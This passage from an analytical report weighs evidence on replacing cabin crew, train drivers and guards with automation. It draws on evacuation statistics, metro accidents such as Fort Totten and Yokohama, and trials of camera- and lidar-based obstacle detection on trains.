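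According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aircraft Escape Slides Faulted in NTSB Study* (2000), at least one slide malfunctioned in 37 per cent of the evacuations that used slides. This is higher than the 15 per cent in AASK partly because it is a share of evacuations rather than of individual slides. The NTSB issued 20 new safety recommendations and repeated three old ones.

Real evacuations also often take longer than the 90 seconds allowed in the certification test. Flight Safety Foundation (1995) summarises a Canadian study of 21 evacuations between 1978 and 1991, of which 14 took more than 90 seconds and five took 90 seconds or less. However, eight of the 21 were planned, and a crew with no fire to escape has good reason to go more slowly to prevent injuries such as broken ankles.

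In a later, larger US review, a committee of regulators, investigators, unions and passenger groups examined nearly 300 evacuations from the previous decade, according to a report to Congress by the FAA (2022). View from the Wing's *Flight Attendant Union Pushes Federal Mandate To Add Crew On Widebody Jets*, a blog post that strongly opposes the union's demand, quotes the FAA as calling the overall level of safety "very high" and saying that its review "did not identify current flight attendant staffing is inadequate". Nobody died in an evacuation in the United States during those ten years.

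This conclusion bears on whether airlines need more crew than the present minimum, which unions and some politicians, including the US senators Duckworth and Baldwin (2026), still dispute. It does not support having fewer. The large aircraft in the review were already carrying crew, so a good record could mean that the minimum is generous or that it is just enough. Crew may also be only part of the reason for the good record, since FAA officials have attributed high survival rates to less flammable cabins and safer seats.

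Aviation Week's *FAA Sees Room For Improving Evacuation Safety* reports that the agency considered most evacuation checklists too complicated and the question of when to evacuate too ambiguous. Too many evacuations took place when there was clearly no emergency, and crews did not always follow the procedures for ordering one. Better information about smoke, heat and engine state might help crews decide. The same ambiguity would apply to an automated system that ordered evacuations, and whoever set its threshold would have to weigh injuries from needless evacuations against deaths from late ones.

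### Haneda, Chicago and Denver

Individual evacuations show more clearly which steps a machine could take. On 2 January 2024, Japan Airlines flight 516, an Airbus A350, struck a coast guard aircraft while landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, but all 379 on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it.

The A350's cabin crew saw flames outside and smoke in the cabin. They judged that only three of the eight exits were safe. At the rear left door, a crew member who could not reach the pilots began evacuating passengers without their order. The public-address system had failed, so the crew shouted and used megaphones to direct people to the open doors.

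Cameras and heat sensors outside the aircraft could probably have helped to choose the exits, and motors could have opened the doors. Automated instructions would have been less certain to reach passengers. An automated voice over the ordinary loudspeakers would have failed with them, whereas a megaphone has its own battery and a crew member can carry it to where people are stuck. An automated cabin would need separate power and speakers at each door. It would also need permission to start an evacuation when the pilots did not answer, which would be a Level 3 function on EASA's scale.

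In October 2016, the pilots of American Airlines flight 383 abandoned their take-off at Chicago after the right engine failed and fuel caught fire. The left engine was still running, but the exits on that side looked safer because the cabin crew could see the fire on the right. According to View from the Wing's summary of the NTSB's findings, a flight attendant departed from procedure by letting passengers out through the left overwing exit, and one passenger was seriously injured. The investigators also blamed the delay in shutting down the left engine, and poor communication within the crew contributed.

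Simple equipment could have helped to prevent this mistake. The aircraft already measures engine speed, and a warning light at each exit could have shown the crew, without any AI, whether the engine was still running. Locking the exit until the engine stopped would be more dangerous, because passengers would be trapped behind a working door if fire blocked the other side. Choosing between fire and engine exhaust requires estimating how fast each danger is growing, and the crew had seconds to do it.

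In March 2025 an American Airlines Boeing 737-800 caught fire at Denver. A letter to the FAA from Senator Duckworth's office describes passengers standing on a wing in hazardous smoke. One passenger remembered smoke filling the cabin while people screamed, pushed and jumped. The letter credits trained crew with getting everyone to safety with minimal injuries, but it was written to press for tougher evacuation standards and is not an accident investigation.

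Smoke detectors could have revealed the danger at Denver, and a camera facing the wing could have shown that people who had left the cabin were not yet safe. With that information, a system might have sent later passengers to another exit. It would have had much more difficulty redirecting people already pushing towards the wing, or helping anyone on the wing who was afraid to climb down.

### Why the statistics cannot settle the question

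Evacuations are rare, and serious ones are much rarer. During the NTSB study, US airlines averaged one evacuation every 11 days, or about one per 336,000 flights. Flight Safety Foundation (1998) gives a higher rate of about one a week for 1994 and 1995. If only one evacuation in 46 is a real emergency, as in the NTSB cases, there is roughly one emergency per 15 million flights. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single emergency and the NTSB picked a few of its cases for their special interest.

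At that rate, a decade of US flying, or about 100 million flights, would include six or seven real emergencies. Suppose that without cabin crew, one in five of these would kill somebody. The chance of a whole decade without a death would still be roughly one in four. Airlines that removed their cabin crews could therefore go years without a death and still be considerably more dangerous than before.

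Directly comparing evacuations with and without cabin crew would take too long. Suppose someone died in 10 per cent of emergency evacuations with crew and 20 per cent of those without. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this doubling, researchers would need about 200 evacuations of each kind. View from the Wing estimates that there are about 30 evacuations a year worldwide. Collecting 400 would take more than 13 years, even if half the world's airliners flew without cabin crew and every evacuation were a real emergency.

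A single accident can also dominate the totals. The Royal Aeronautical Society lists the 1980 fire on a Saudi airliner at Riyadh, in which all 301 people on board died, including 14 crew, although the aircraft had landed. It also lists a 2016 Emirates crash-landing at Dubai that all 300 people on board survived. Both aircraft carried a full crew. The result of a comparison between deaths with and without crew could reverse depending on which group included one such accident.

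Evacuation records also omit emergencies that cabin crew resolve before anyone has to evacuate. If a crew member puts out a battery fire over the ocean and the aircraft lands normally, the flight never enters a database like AASK. Without crew, some of those flights could end in evacuations or in fires that nobody survives, but data on past evacuations cannot be used to estimate how many.

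## The operating record of trains without drivers or guards

No large airliner carries passengers without cabin crew, but driverless metros have carried passengers since 1981. Accidents on these metros show more directly what an absent member of staff might have done.

### The extent of driverless metros

Unattended (GoA4) metro lines totalled 2,279 kilometres in 60 cities at the end of 2023, or 11 per cent of the world's metro length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) gave 1,026 kilometres in 42 cities for the end of 2018, so the length more than doubled in five years. Riyadh has since opened six driverless lines, with a combined length of 176 kilometres according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025).

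These totals depend on what counts as a metro. UITP's survey includes some monorails and people movers, provided they have their own right of way and trains of at least two cars. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found only 1,686 kilometres in 2023. That is a quarter less, probably because the study used a narrower definition.

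UITP's survey covers line length, trains and passengers but not accidents, so it supplies only the denominator of an accident rate. All metros together carried 58 billion passengers in 2023. Driverless lines had 9 per cent of the cars, and if each car carried as many passengers as the average metro car, those lines carried about 5 billion.

UITP's annual figures from 2000 to 2023 add up to about 17,900 kilometre-years of driverless operation (a kilometre-year is one kilometre of line open for one year), and 47 per cent of that total comes from the last five of those years. Faults that take decades to develop have had little time to appear on most driverless lines.

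Honolulu's Skyline, an elevated driverless line, opened three years ago. Its project director, Vance Tsuda, claims that no crash or injury has been associated with automation, according to KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, an Associated Press story from October 2026. Tsuda is defending his own project, and his claim excludes any injury he would attribute to another cause. Even if he is right, three years without such an accident is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one a year.

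Paris has a longer record on an older railway. Its Line 1 opened in 1900 and was converted to driverless running in 2011 and 2012. Line 4 followed and has been fully driverless since early 2024. Other cities are attempting similar conversions, and Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* covers the one on Madrid's Line 6. A converted line keeps its tunnels, stations and most of its passengers, so comparing accidents before and after should be fairer than comparing a new line with an old one. But Paris also installed platform doors, which stop people falling onto the track whether or not the train has a driver. A city can get that benefit and keep its train operators, as London has on the Jubilee line, where some stations have platform doors.

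### Driverless freight trains

The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2018, supervised from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. These trains run long distances on open track with level crossings, so they face hazards that metros avoid. In May 2024 one ran into stationary wagons and derailed, without injuring anyone.

Rio Tinto's trains carry no passengers, so nobody can get caught in a door, fall ill or climb down onto the track in a panic, and a broken-down train can stand in the desert until a repair crew arrives. The company's record is therefore useful evidence about driving a train remotely over long distances, but it provides almost none about the work of a guard or attendant.

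### The Fort Totten collision

In June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people on the moving train died, including its operator. The moving train was running at GoA2. The fault was in train protection, which a driverless line would depend on even more.

According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the system detected trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails of each section of track to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, so a section is treated as occupied when the receiver doesn't detect it. At Fort Totten, a stray signal from the transmitter reached the receiver through the equipment racks, so the section appeared empty while a train was standing on it.

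Five days earlier, technicians had replaced a part and raised the transmitter power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit work. This also made the stray signal strong enough to pass for the real one. From then on, the system failed to detect almost every train that crossed the section. An undetected train received no speed command and began to brake, but most trains had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, a train in heavy traffic entered the faulty section at only about 40 kilometres per hour and stopped entirely inside it. The system then commanded the train behind to accelerate to 89 kilometres per hour.

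The second operator pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stationary train. NTSB investigators concluded that she could not have stopped in time once the train came into full view.

Train operators had done better in 2005, when a section near Rosslyn station failed in the same way. Two operators in turn saw a stationary train ahead, realised that their own was not slowing down, and braked. They estimated that they stopped about 15 and 6 metres short. A driverless train without forward-looking sensors would probably have crashed both times. A person on board could therefore guard against this fault, but only if they could see far enough along the track to stop in time.

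Software could have provided another safeguard. After the Rosslyn incidents, Washington's engineers wrote a program to search past data for trains that the system had stopped detecting, and recommended running it once a month. A manager later found no records that anyone had done so. A monthly check could still have missed a fault only five days old, and the NTSB recommended automatic checks in real time. The control centre already received about 8,000 track alarms a week, far too many for its staff to notice the ones that mattered.

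The operator of the stationary train survived and was helping passengers before the first police officer arrived. He asked them to move away from smoke, opened a door with its emergency lever, reported the location by radio and asked for the power to be cut. The collision had cut power to his own track, but the power rail on the neighbouring track stayed live for about 12 minutes while passengers were on the ground. He could not have saved the nine people who died in the other train. That train's operator died in the crash, as cabin crew sometimes do.

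### The Yokohama reversal

On 1 June 2019 a driverless train carrying 25 passengers left Shin-Sugita station in Yokohama in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the line. The accident injured 17 people, 12 of them seriously.

A broken cable caused the accident, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021). Vibration had rubbed the poorly protected cable against a steel edge until its insulation wore through. The cable carried the direction of travel to the motor controllers. When it broke, they kept using the last direction stored in their memory, which was towards the buffers. The station's computer checked the direction through a different, working circuit and cleared the train to leave. Nothing on the train could detect that it was running backwards.

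The train moved for about eight seconds and reached 25 kilometres per hour. Its recorded speed began to fall before the emergency brake command, then dropped by more than 11 kilometres per hour in a fifth of a second, which is faster than any brake could slow it. The automatic system therefore seems not to have slowed the train before it hit the buffers.

A driver would probably have prevented this accident. At the recorded acceleration, the train covered roughly 28 metres before the impact. A driver who braked after three seconds, at a modest 1 metre per second squared, would have stopped it within about 7 metres of its starting point. An attendant among the passengers might have taken longer to realise what was happening and reach an emergency button. A sensor that compared the train's movement with its ordered direction could have reacted faster than either, so the accident supports improving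 the automation as much as it supports having a driver.

The line had run without drivers since 1994, but this type of train entered service only in 2011, so years of good results with older trains could not reveal a fault in it. The Board found that the railway company and the manufacturers had not properly agreed on the specifications or checked the safety of the design.

The train's dispatchers saw that the emergency brake had operated, then heard about the injuries from a passenger on the intercom and from station staff. Staff boarded the train within about three minutes, and an ambulance crew arrived 12 minutes later. The train had stopped out of line with the platform gates, so staff had to open a gate that happened to face one of its doors. Passengers in a similar crash between stations would have waited longer for help.

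Another Japanese accident shows the limits of remote monitoring more clearly. In 2021, an earthquake derailed an automatically operated train. About ten minutes later, a dispatcher restored the power to bring it to a station by remote control, causing a short circuit with sparks and smoke under the floor. A member of staff on board would probably have noticed the derailment and could have warned the dispatcher not to restore the power.

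### Passengers caught in doors

In January 2022 a woman died on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 after a platform door trapped her and a train struck her. OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the death to a malfunction or operational error in AI-controlled safety mechanisms. The entry is poor evidence that AI failed, because its summary is AI-generated, "malfunction or operational error" covers almost any cause, and platform doors do not need AI. Someone watching the door might have stopped the train, but an attendant could have been several carriages away.

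London's automatically driven lines have an operator in the cab, but similar accidents still happen there. In January 2018, a Central line train trapped a passenger in its doors at Notting Hill Gate and dragged her about 75 metres along the platform and another 15 metres into the tunnel, according to *Notting Hill Gate* (2018) by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). The train reached 35 kilometres per hour before the emergency brakes stopped it, and the passenger was seriously injured.

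Two more accidents, at Archway and Chalk Farm on the Northern line, began when a passenger's coat got caught in the doors and the door sensors did not detect it. At Chalk Farm, the operator was unaware of the passenger both before departure and while the train was dragging them. RAIB's *Trap and drag accidents at Archway and Chalk Farm stations* (2024) adds that automatic driving may have affected the operators' actions. An operator in the cab may therefore miss the same thing as the sensor, particularly if automation has changed how they work.

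Tsuda argues that a person is far more likely than a machine to overlook an open door and let the train leave. This is plausible when the door is wide open, because a simple switch can detect that, but less convincing when the door has closed on a strap or the edge of a coat, because the switch may register it as shut.

In April 2025, a crowded driverless metro train in Sydney ran at high speed from Chatswood to Crows Nest with a door open (O'Sullivan, 2025, *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train*). The control centre had tried and failed to fix the door remotely, and two members of staff stood beside it during the journey. They could keep passengers away from the gap, which the control centre could not. But the train should not have been moving at all. An automatic train would not normally leave with a door open, so someone had presumably overridden the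 safeguard.

### Driver-only operation in Britain

Britain has removed the guard from many trains and given the driver control of the doors, an arrangement known as driver-only operation. It is the closest large-scale test of removing onboard staff from ordinary railways.

RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, concluded from decades of data that having the driver do this job does not increase the risk to passengers. In 2017 the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reviewed plans to extend the practice on Southern trains. It found that the practice met the legal requirements for safe operation, given suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff, and asked for better camera images and station lighting where these were poor.

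ASLEF, the drivers' union, and RMT, which represents many guards, saw those conditions as the weak point. They argued that a driver has only a few seconds to check many small images of a crowded platform. They also said that guards protect passengers in ways unrelated to doors, such as dealing with assaults and evacuations, or taking charge if the driver is hurt. ORR and RSSB's conclusions about departure do not address that second argument. Both sides had a financial interest, since the unions wanted to protect jobs and the railway companies that fund RSSB stood to save on wages.

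Later accidents support part of the unions' case. In November 2024 an Elizabeth line train left Ealing Broadway with a passenger's hand trapped in its doors and dragged the passenger, still on their feet, about 12 metres. Another passenger and a member of platform staff pulled the person free, according to RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026). Elizabeth line trains have no guard, and a guard checking the doors might have spotted the hand, but the accident also shows that staff can help from the platform. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2026) repeats an earlier recommendation that companies address over-reliance on door controls to detect trapped objects.

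Dragging accidents are rare. A review by Australia's rail safety regulator found that only a small proportion of incidents in which doors catch people or their belongings end in dragging (ONRSR, 2019). London Underground puts the chance of a train trapping and dragging a passenger at one in four million, according to the Islington Tribune's *Passenger aged 101 dragged along platform after coat got stuck*. If that means one in four million passenger journeys, a metro carrying a billion passengers a year would have 250 such accidents. If it means train departures, the number would be far lower. A comparison of driver-only trains with guarded or driverless ones would need to use the same denominator for each.

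### The plans for Washington and Los Angeles

In April 2026, the board of Washington's Metro backed a plan to spend nearly $1 billion upgrading the Red Line, where the Fort Totten collision happened. Trains could run without anyone in the cab as early as 2033. Los Angeles is studying a new driverless underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains, where trains would be shorter and more frequent than on a conventional line. Both plans include platform-edge barriers or doors, and both still face financial and technical hurdles.

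Supporters point to the many driverless metros abroad and to long-term wage savings. Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that campaigns for automation, told the Associated Press that a train on a fixed track should be much easier to automate than a car on a road full of obstacles. He is right about driving, but in an emergency a car can usually pull over so that its passengers can get out, while a train may stop in a tunnel beside a live rail.

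John Samuelsen, international president of the Transport Workers Union, calls automation "a catastrophe waiting to happen" and warns that passengers would have to evacuate themselves. Fort Totten gives his argument some support, since passengers were on the ground while the neighbouring live rail was still on. The industry takes the problem seriously too, and in August 2025 UITP published a paper on spontaneous evacuation from GoA4 trains. Platform doors make no difference to people leaving a train between stations. Whether such an evacuation would lead to a catastrophe depends on how quickly the control centre could cut the power and get staff to the train.

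Randy Clarke, who runs Washington's Metro, says that workers will still have to respond to emergencies even if none are needed to drive. This leaves a narrower dispute over where those workers should be. Keeping an attendant on every train would greatly weaken both Samuelsen's objection and the case for savings. If the workers waited at stations, Metro would save more, but passengers would be without staff for the first few minutes of an emergency. Where the workers are could matter most in Los Angeles, because a tunnel under mountains is likely to have long stretches between stations.

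Clarke also says that the Fort Totten crash had nothing to do with the automatic driving that Metro restored to the Red Line in 2024. The investigation supports him on the cause, because a train under manual control gets its speed limits from the same detection system. But operators caught the fault at Rosslyn, and removing them would remove that safeguard. Metro would need to show that its detection equipment, and the checks on it, are now good enough for trains to run without operators.

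David King, who researches automated transport at Arizona State University, expects the public to demand a perfect record from a publicly run system. If he is right, a driverless line could lose public support after a single crash, even if it kills fewer people than one with drivers.

### Comparing driverless and driven lines

A simple comparison of deaths on driverless and driven lines would probably make driverless trains look safer than they are. Most driverless lines are fairly new, with modern signalling, and many have platform doors, while many driven metros have old equipment and open platform edges. Fewer deaths on the driverless lines could therefore be due to the doors or the newer equipment rather than to removing the driver.

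Driverless lines also have a small share of the world's metro operating record. From 2011 to 2023, they made up less than 8 per cent of metro kilometre-years, according to UITP's annual figures. If all metros together had ten fatal train collisions in that time, and driverless and driven lines were equally dangerous per kilometre, there would be about a 45 per cent chance that none of the ten happened on a driverless line. A driverless record without such a collision could therefore easily be due to luck.

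A better study would follow individual lines before and after conversion, and record separately when platform doors came into use and when drivers were removed. It would also count injuries during breakdowns and evacuations, when onboard staff have the most to do, and incidents like those at Rosslyn, in which a person prevented a crash.

The faults at Fort Totten and Yokohama arose in rule-based systems, so they provide no evidence about machine learning. A learned perception system might have helped at Fort Totten, because it could have braked as soon as it recognised the stationary train, whereas a person needs time to start doubting a system they trust. But the curve and fence that obstructed the operator's view would also have obstructed the view of a camera at the front of the train.

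## Tests of obstacle detection by train drivers and by machines

On open track, the driver is usually the only safeguard against hitting a person, a car or a fallen tree. Anyone who wants a machine to take over this task needs to know how well drivers detect obstacles, but railway companies rarely publish records of the obstacles their drivers missed.

### How far ahead drivers notice obstacles

In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) describe what they believe is the first open set of simulator measurements of drivers. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, a government institute that is preparing for the approval of driverless trains. The data contain 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers, 25 in one simulator and 18 in another.

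The drivers ran simulated trains at 40, 100 or 160 kilometres per hour and sounded the horn when they saw a cube on or beside the track. The cubes measured 90 or 180 centimetres and were either the bright orange of a German railway safety jacket or a duller brown. The researchers also varied the train protection system. Each cube appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track, and the computer recorded the reaction time and the remaining distance.

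These conditions probably made the drivers better at detecting obstacles than they would be in normal service. They knew that cubes would appear, and on one route they met eight in under half an hour. A driver on a real railway can go a very long time without meeting an obstacle. The drivers also did not have to decide whether to brake. In one simulator, a cube of a given size took up nearly twice the visual angle that it did in the other, which made it easier to spot.

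Neither the cleaned data nor the project's report gives the most important number, which is how many cubes the drivers never noticed. Reaction times describe only the drivers who reacted, and a regulator also needs to know how often drivers fail to react.

Tagiew and Balaji also collected detection distances from older field experiments and accident records. The table below shows some of them. The right-hand column is a calculation that assumes the train starts braking at 0.7 metres per second squared as soon as the driver sees the object.

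| Object and conditions | Origin | Distance at detection | Highest speed from which the train could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, day | German field experiments | 400 m | 85 km/h |
| Car, day | German field experiments | 300 m | 74 km/h |
| Person, day | German field experiments | 240 m | 66 km/h |
| Person or car, night | German field experiments | under 60 m | under 33 km/h |
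| Child-sized target, good visibility | Russian field experiments | 186 m (mean) | 58 km/h |
| Fallen tree | Japanese accident records | 60 m (median) | 33 km/h |
| Fallen rock | Japanese accident records | 30 m (median) | 23 km/h |

The distances for trees and rocks are short partly because they come from accident records, which leave out cases where the driver saw the obstacle early enough to stop.

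### Why seeing the obstacle is often not enough

The braking formula behind train protection can be rearranged to give a stopping distance of *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is the train's speed and *b* is its deceleration. At 160 kilometres per hour (44.4 metres per second) and a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 1,400 metres. At the same deceleration, a driver who sees a person 240 metres ahead can stop in time only if the train is going slower than about 65 kilometres per hour. Allowing two seconds for the driver to react lowers the limit to about 61 kilometres per hour.

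Braking from 160 kilometres per hour over those 240 metres would only slow the train to about 146 kilometres per hour by the time it reached the person. The horn is more useful, because it gives the person up to five seconds to get out of the way.

Accident data support the same conclusion. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent) and 12 per cent in all conditions. Even at the upper end of that interval, drivers fail to prevent most collisions, and often no driver could have prevented them.

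If the 12 per cent is right, a train with no lookout would have only about 13 per cent more collisions than a train with a driver. That estimate may be too low, because collisions that drivers avoided by sounding the horn may never have been recorded.

### From camera image to brake command

The machines on trial all do roughly the same work in the same order:

1. Cameras record the track ahead, often together with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Some trains also carry thermal cameras or radar.
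2. A neural network finds objects in each image and assigns each one a type, such as person or train.
3. Tracking software follows each object from image to image and filters out detections that are probably spurious.
4. The software estimates the distance to the object, either from the lidar or from the small differences between the images of two cameras side by side.
5. It works out where the track runs and how far the object is from it.
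6. It compares the object with a digital map, so that it doesn't treat a platform or a signal post as an obstacle.
7. A separate module decides whether to sound the horn, slow down, stop or alert the control centre.

Driverless cars also have to detect obstacles, but a train can't steer, so the danger depends on whether the object is in its path. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, gives two reasons why the criteria for cars don't carry over to trains. Obstacles have to be located relative to the track, and trains need to detect them at different distances than cars do.

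*RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) uses a single camera on a tram and estimates how far objects are from the track by comparing distances in the image with the standard gap of 1,435 millimetres between the rails. For example, if the rails are 60 pixels apart where a pedestrian is standing, and the pedestrian is 90 pixels from the nearest rail, the pedestrian is about 2.2 metres from that rail. The system is meant to warn the tram driver, who still does the braking.

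A Dutch prototype stops the train if it detects an object between the rails or within half a metre of them, and slows it for objects up to 1.5 metres away. In *Results of automatically stabling a train*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) put the maximum delay in the main computers at 0.42 seconds and allow one second for the whole chain from camera to brakes. Most drivers take longer to react, but the time saved matters little if the camera can't detect obstacles from far enough away.

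### Depot moves and empty runs

The Dutch prototype provides the most detailed published results. The railway company Nederlandse Spoorwegen and the train manufacturer CAF fitted it to an ordinary passenger train, which they ran between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. EU-Rail also used this line to demonstrate remote driving. The train made 49 autonomous runs, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. It carried no passengers, and a safety driver on board could take over at any time.

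Those kilometres provide little evidence about obstacle detection, which the team tested separately in shunting yards, in daylight and good weather. In the moving tests, the train ran at 20 kilometres per hour, and the obstacles were mostly buffer stops, other trains and a mannequin in a reflective vest. Because of early faults, the safety drivers had to intervene as the train approached obstacles. Once the team had fixed the faults, the train always stopped at least 15 metres short, the safety distance the team had set in advance.

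Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles in these tests, but they mention only "at least 10" runs with mannequins. Ten runs without a miss are statistically compatible with a system that misses one person in four.

In stationary tests, the stereo camera consistently detected people up to 50 metres away, and trains and buffer stops up to 70. A second set of sensors, with a lidar and a zoom camera, reached 70 and 90 metres, but the team did not use it while the train was moving because it still had reliability problems. Drivers in the German field experiments saw a person in a safety jacket at a median distance of 400 metres, eight times as far as the stereo camera. Consistent detection is a stricter test than a median distance, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

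Braakman and colleagues calculate that, with a detection range of 50 metres, the train can stop in time from speeds up to 34 kilometres per hour. They assume maximum braking of 1.1 metres per second squared. With the gentler 0.7 used above, the limit would be about 28 kilometres per hour. On the main line the train reached at least 80 kilometres per hour, and even by their figures it needs 247 metres to stop from that speed. The line also has three level crossings. For most of the journey, then, the safety driver kept watch for obstacles, as far as anyone could.

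Braakman and colleagues suggest that the railway could consider a limit of 30 kilometres per hour outside the yards and stations. The 8 kilometres between the two towns would then take 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 in the trial. The longer journey could be acceptable for an empty train, but on a busy line it would delay the trains behind.

*AutomatedTrain*, the German project, reached a similar stage in 2026. It fitted a Siemens Mireo regional train with equipment that prepares the train, tests it and drives it from a siding to a platform at up to 40 kilometres per hour, braking for obstacles. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes this as a demonstration "on an open rail network". According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, however, the complete system was tested at Siemens' own test centre at Wegberg-Wildenrath, where the public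 has no access to the track. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that the partners then presented the project at a railway facility in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September.

The project's aim was to show that such a journey is technically feasible. Completing the journey and braking for obstacles that the engineers put in front of the train is enough to show this, but estimating how often the train would fail to detect an obstacle takes many more attempts.

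Depots are a sensible place to begin because speeds are low, so a short detection range is enough, and no passengers are on board. But success there would show only that a machine can do the easiest part of the driver's lookout. Some depot work may not need a machine-learned lookout. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn (2025) announced a follow-on project in which a person in the depot will drive an ICE 4, a German high-speed train, by remote control over a public 5G network.

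### Shadow mode, test cars and passenger service

The obstacle detection on *AutomatedTrain*'s second train, in Stuttgart, runs in shadow mode, which means it records what it would have done while the driver operates the train as usual. The two trains have almost the same sensors but different detection software, so Digitale Schiene Deutschland can compare how each program responds to unusual events.

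Shadow mode exposes the software to real weather, platforms and trespassers without putting anyone at risk. It reveals false alarms well, because every needless brake command shows up in the data, but it reveals misses less reliably. If neither the driver nor the software noticed a person beside the track, someone would have to search the recordings to find out. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened after the software's decision, because the train never acts on it.

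In the Czech Republic, the signalling company AŽD has rebuilt a 1976 diesel railbus as a test car called EDITA, which has no passenger seats. *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (Kampík, 2026) lists two cameras with different focal lengths, two lidars and an infrared camera at each end. Trials on a regional line checked that components from several suppliers worked together. This matters for building a common European system, but it does not show how reliably the car detects a child.

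The Czech trials also included a detector at a level crossing, which may be the more important idea. The detector monitors the whole danger zone in three dimensions and detects an obstacle in less than 0.6 seconds. The signalling system then sends approaching trains an instruction to slow to 10 kilometres per hour before the crossing. Kampík, who works for AŽD, says this allows intervention up to 12 seconds earlier than with traditional systems. At 100 kilometres per hour, a train covers 333 metres in 12 seconds, which is further than a driver can usually see a pedestrian.

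A detector beside the track doesn't need to see far, and it works just as well if the crossing is around a bend. Installing detectors along every kilometre of a rural line would be too expensive, but railways could install them at crossings. They could also help trains that keep their drivers.

Copenhagen has the most advanced plans for passenger trains. On 5 February 2026, the Danish railway company DSB signed a contract for at least 226 fully automatic trains for the S-Bane, the city's suburban railway, according to Transportnyhederne's *Kontrakt om fuldautomatiske S-tog er underskrevet* (2026). Head Topics' *Fremtidens S-bane* describes the project as converting an existing open network, with driverless trains on the Ring line from 2032 and on the whole network around 2040.

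This is a purchase and a timetable, so it offers no evidence yet about safety. It is also unclear how much the S-Bane will depend on machine-learned obstacle detection. The plans include new metro-style signalling and platform equipment, including cameras, and DSB has ordered station automation systems from Hitachi, as Eurailpress' *Hitachi soll Automatisierungssysteme für S-Bahn Kopenhagen liefern* reports. If DSB relies mainly on signalling, fences and platform equipment, the S-Bane's record will provide as little evidence about machine-learned perception as a metro's does.

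*AutomatedTrain* builds on the European Train Control System, but less than 2 per cent of the German rail network had that system in 2025, according to an AFP story on Boursorama, *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* (2026). In the same story, the head of OTIV, a Belgian company that develops train automation, says an enormous amount of work remains on approvals and regulations.

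### Rare objects, darkness and fog

The neural network on the Dutch train was built to recognise people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles, but not fallen trees, rocks or cows. The train would have carried on towards one of those obstacles unless the network misclassified it as one of the four types it recognised. The team chose these types because they appeared in its recordings, but the objects most likely to derail a train may not appear in a few months of recordings from one line.

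One way around this problem is to detect any solid object in the train's path, whatever it is. The Dutch team tried this by grouping lidar distance measurements into three-dimensional shapes, without a neural network. The method showed promise, but they tested it only with the train standing still. Another way is to have software flag anything unlike its training data. *Safe.trAIn*, a German research project on driverless regional trains, developed a method for this called PROWL, which doesn't need labelled examples of the unfamiliar objects. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes PROWL as one part of a wider safety case, and the project's main results are methods and draft standards. Once an unknown object is flagged, the system must still determine whether it is a hazard, such as a boulder, or something harmless, such as a plastic bag.

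*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the same project's approach to a regional train and identifies three problems as especially critical: wrong labels in the data, flaws in synthetic images, and lack of robustness. If someone forgets to mark a person in a training image, the network learns to ignore similar people, and if the same mistake occurs in the test images, the test counts the miss as a correct answer. Synthetic images can supply thousands of examples of fallen trees without the need to photograph them, but a network may learn to recognise the drawing style instead of the tree.

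Testing for rare failures also takes very many trials. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses no more than one obstacle in 100,000, the SIL 4 rate from the earlier example, would take about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. The Dutch team used 9,435 images for training and testing combined, and many of them show the same scenes.

Using several sensors can reduce the number of misses, provided they fail independently. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* relies on this in its design for freight trains. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 100, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. But if one encounter in 1,000 takes place in fog so thick that neither sensor works, the combined miss rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of the misses happen in fog. A third sensor that the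 fog also blinds would hardly help.

The Dutch trials included some light to moderate rain but no night runs, snow or severe weather. Fog and snow would probably impair the machine, as they do drivers. Darkness might not, because a lidar supplies its own light. Drivers in the German experiments saw people at less than 60 metres at night. Based on preliminary tests at CAF, Braakman and colleagues expect the lidar's range to increase after dark and reflective vests to become easier to detect. If larger trials confirm this, a machine could most easily outperform a driver at night.

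### False alarms and needless braking

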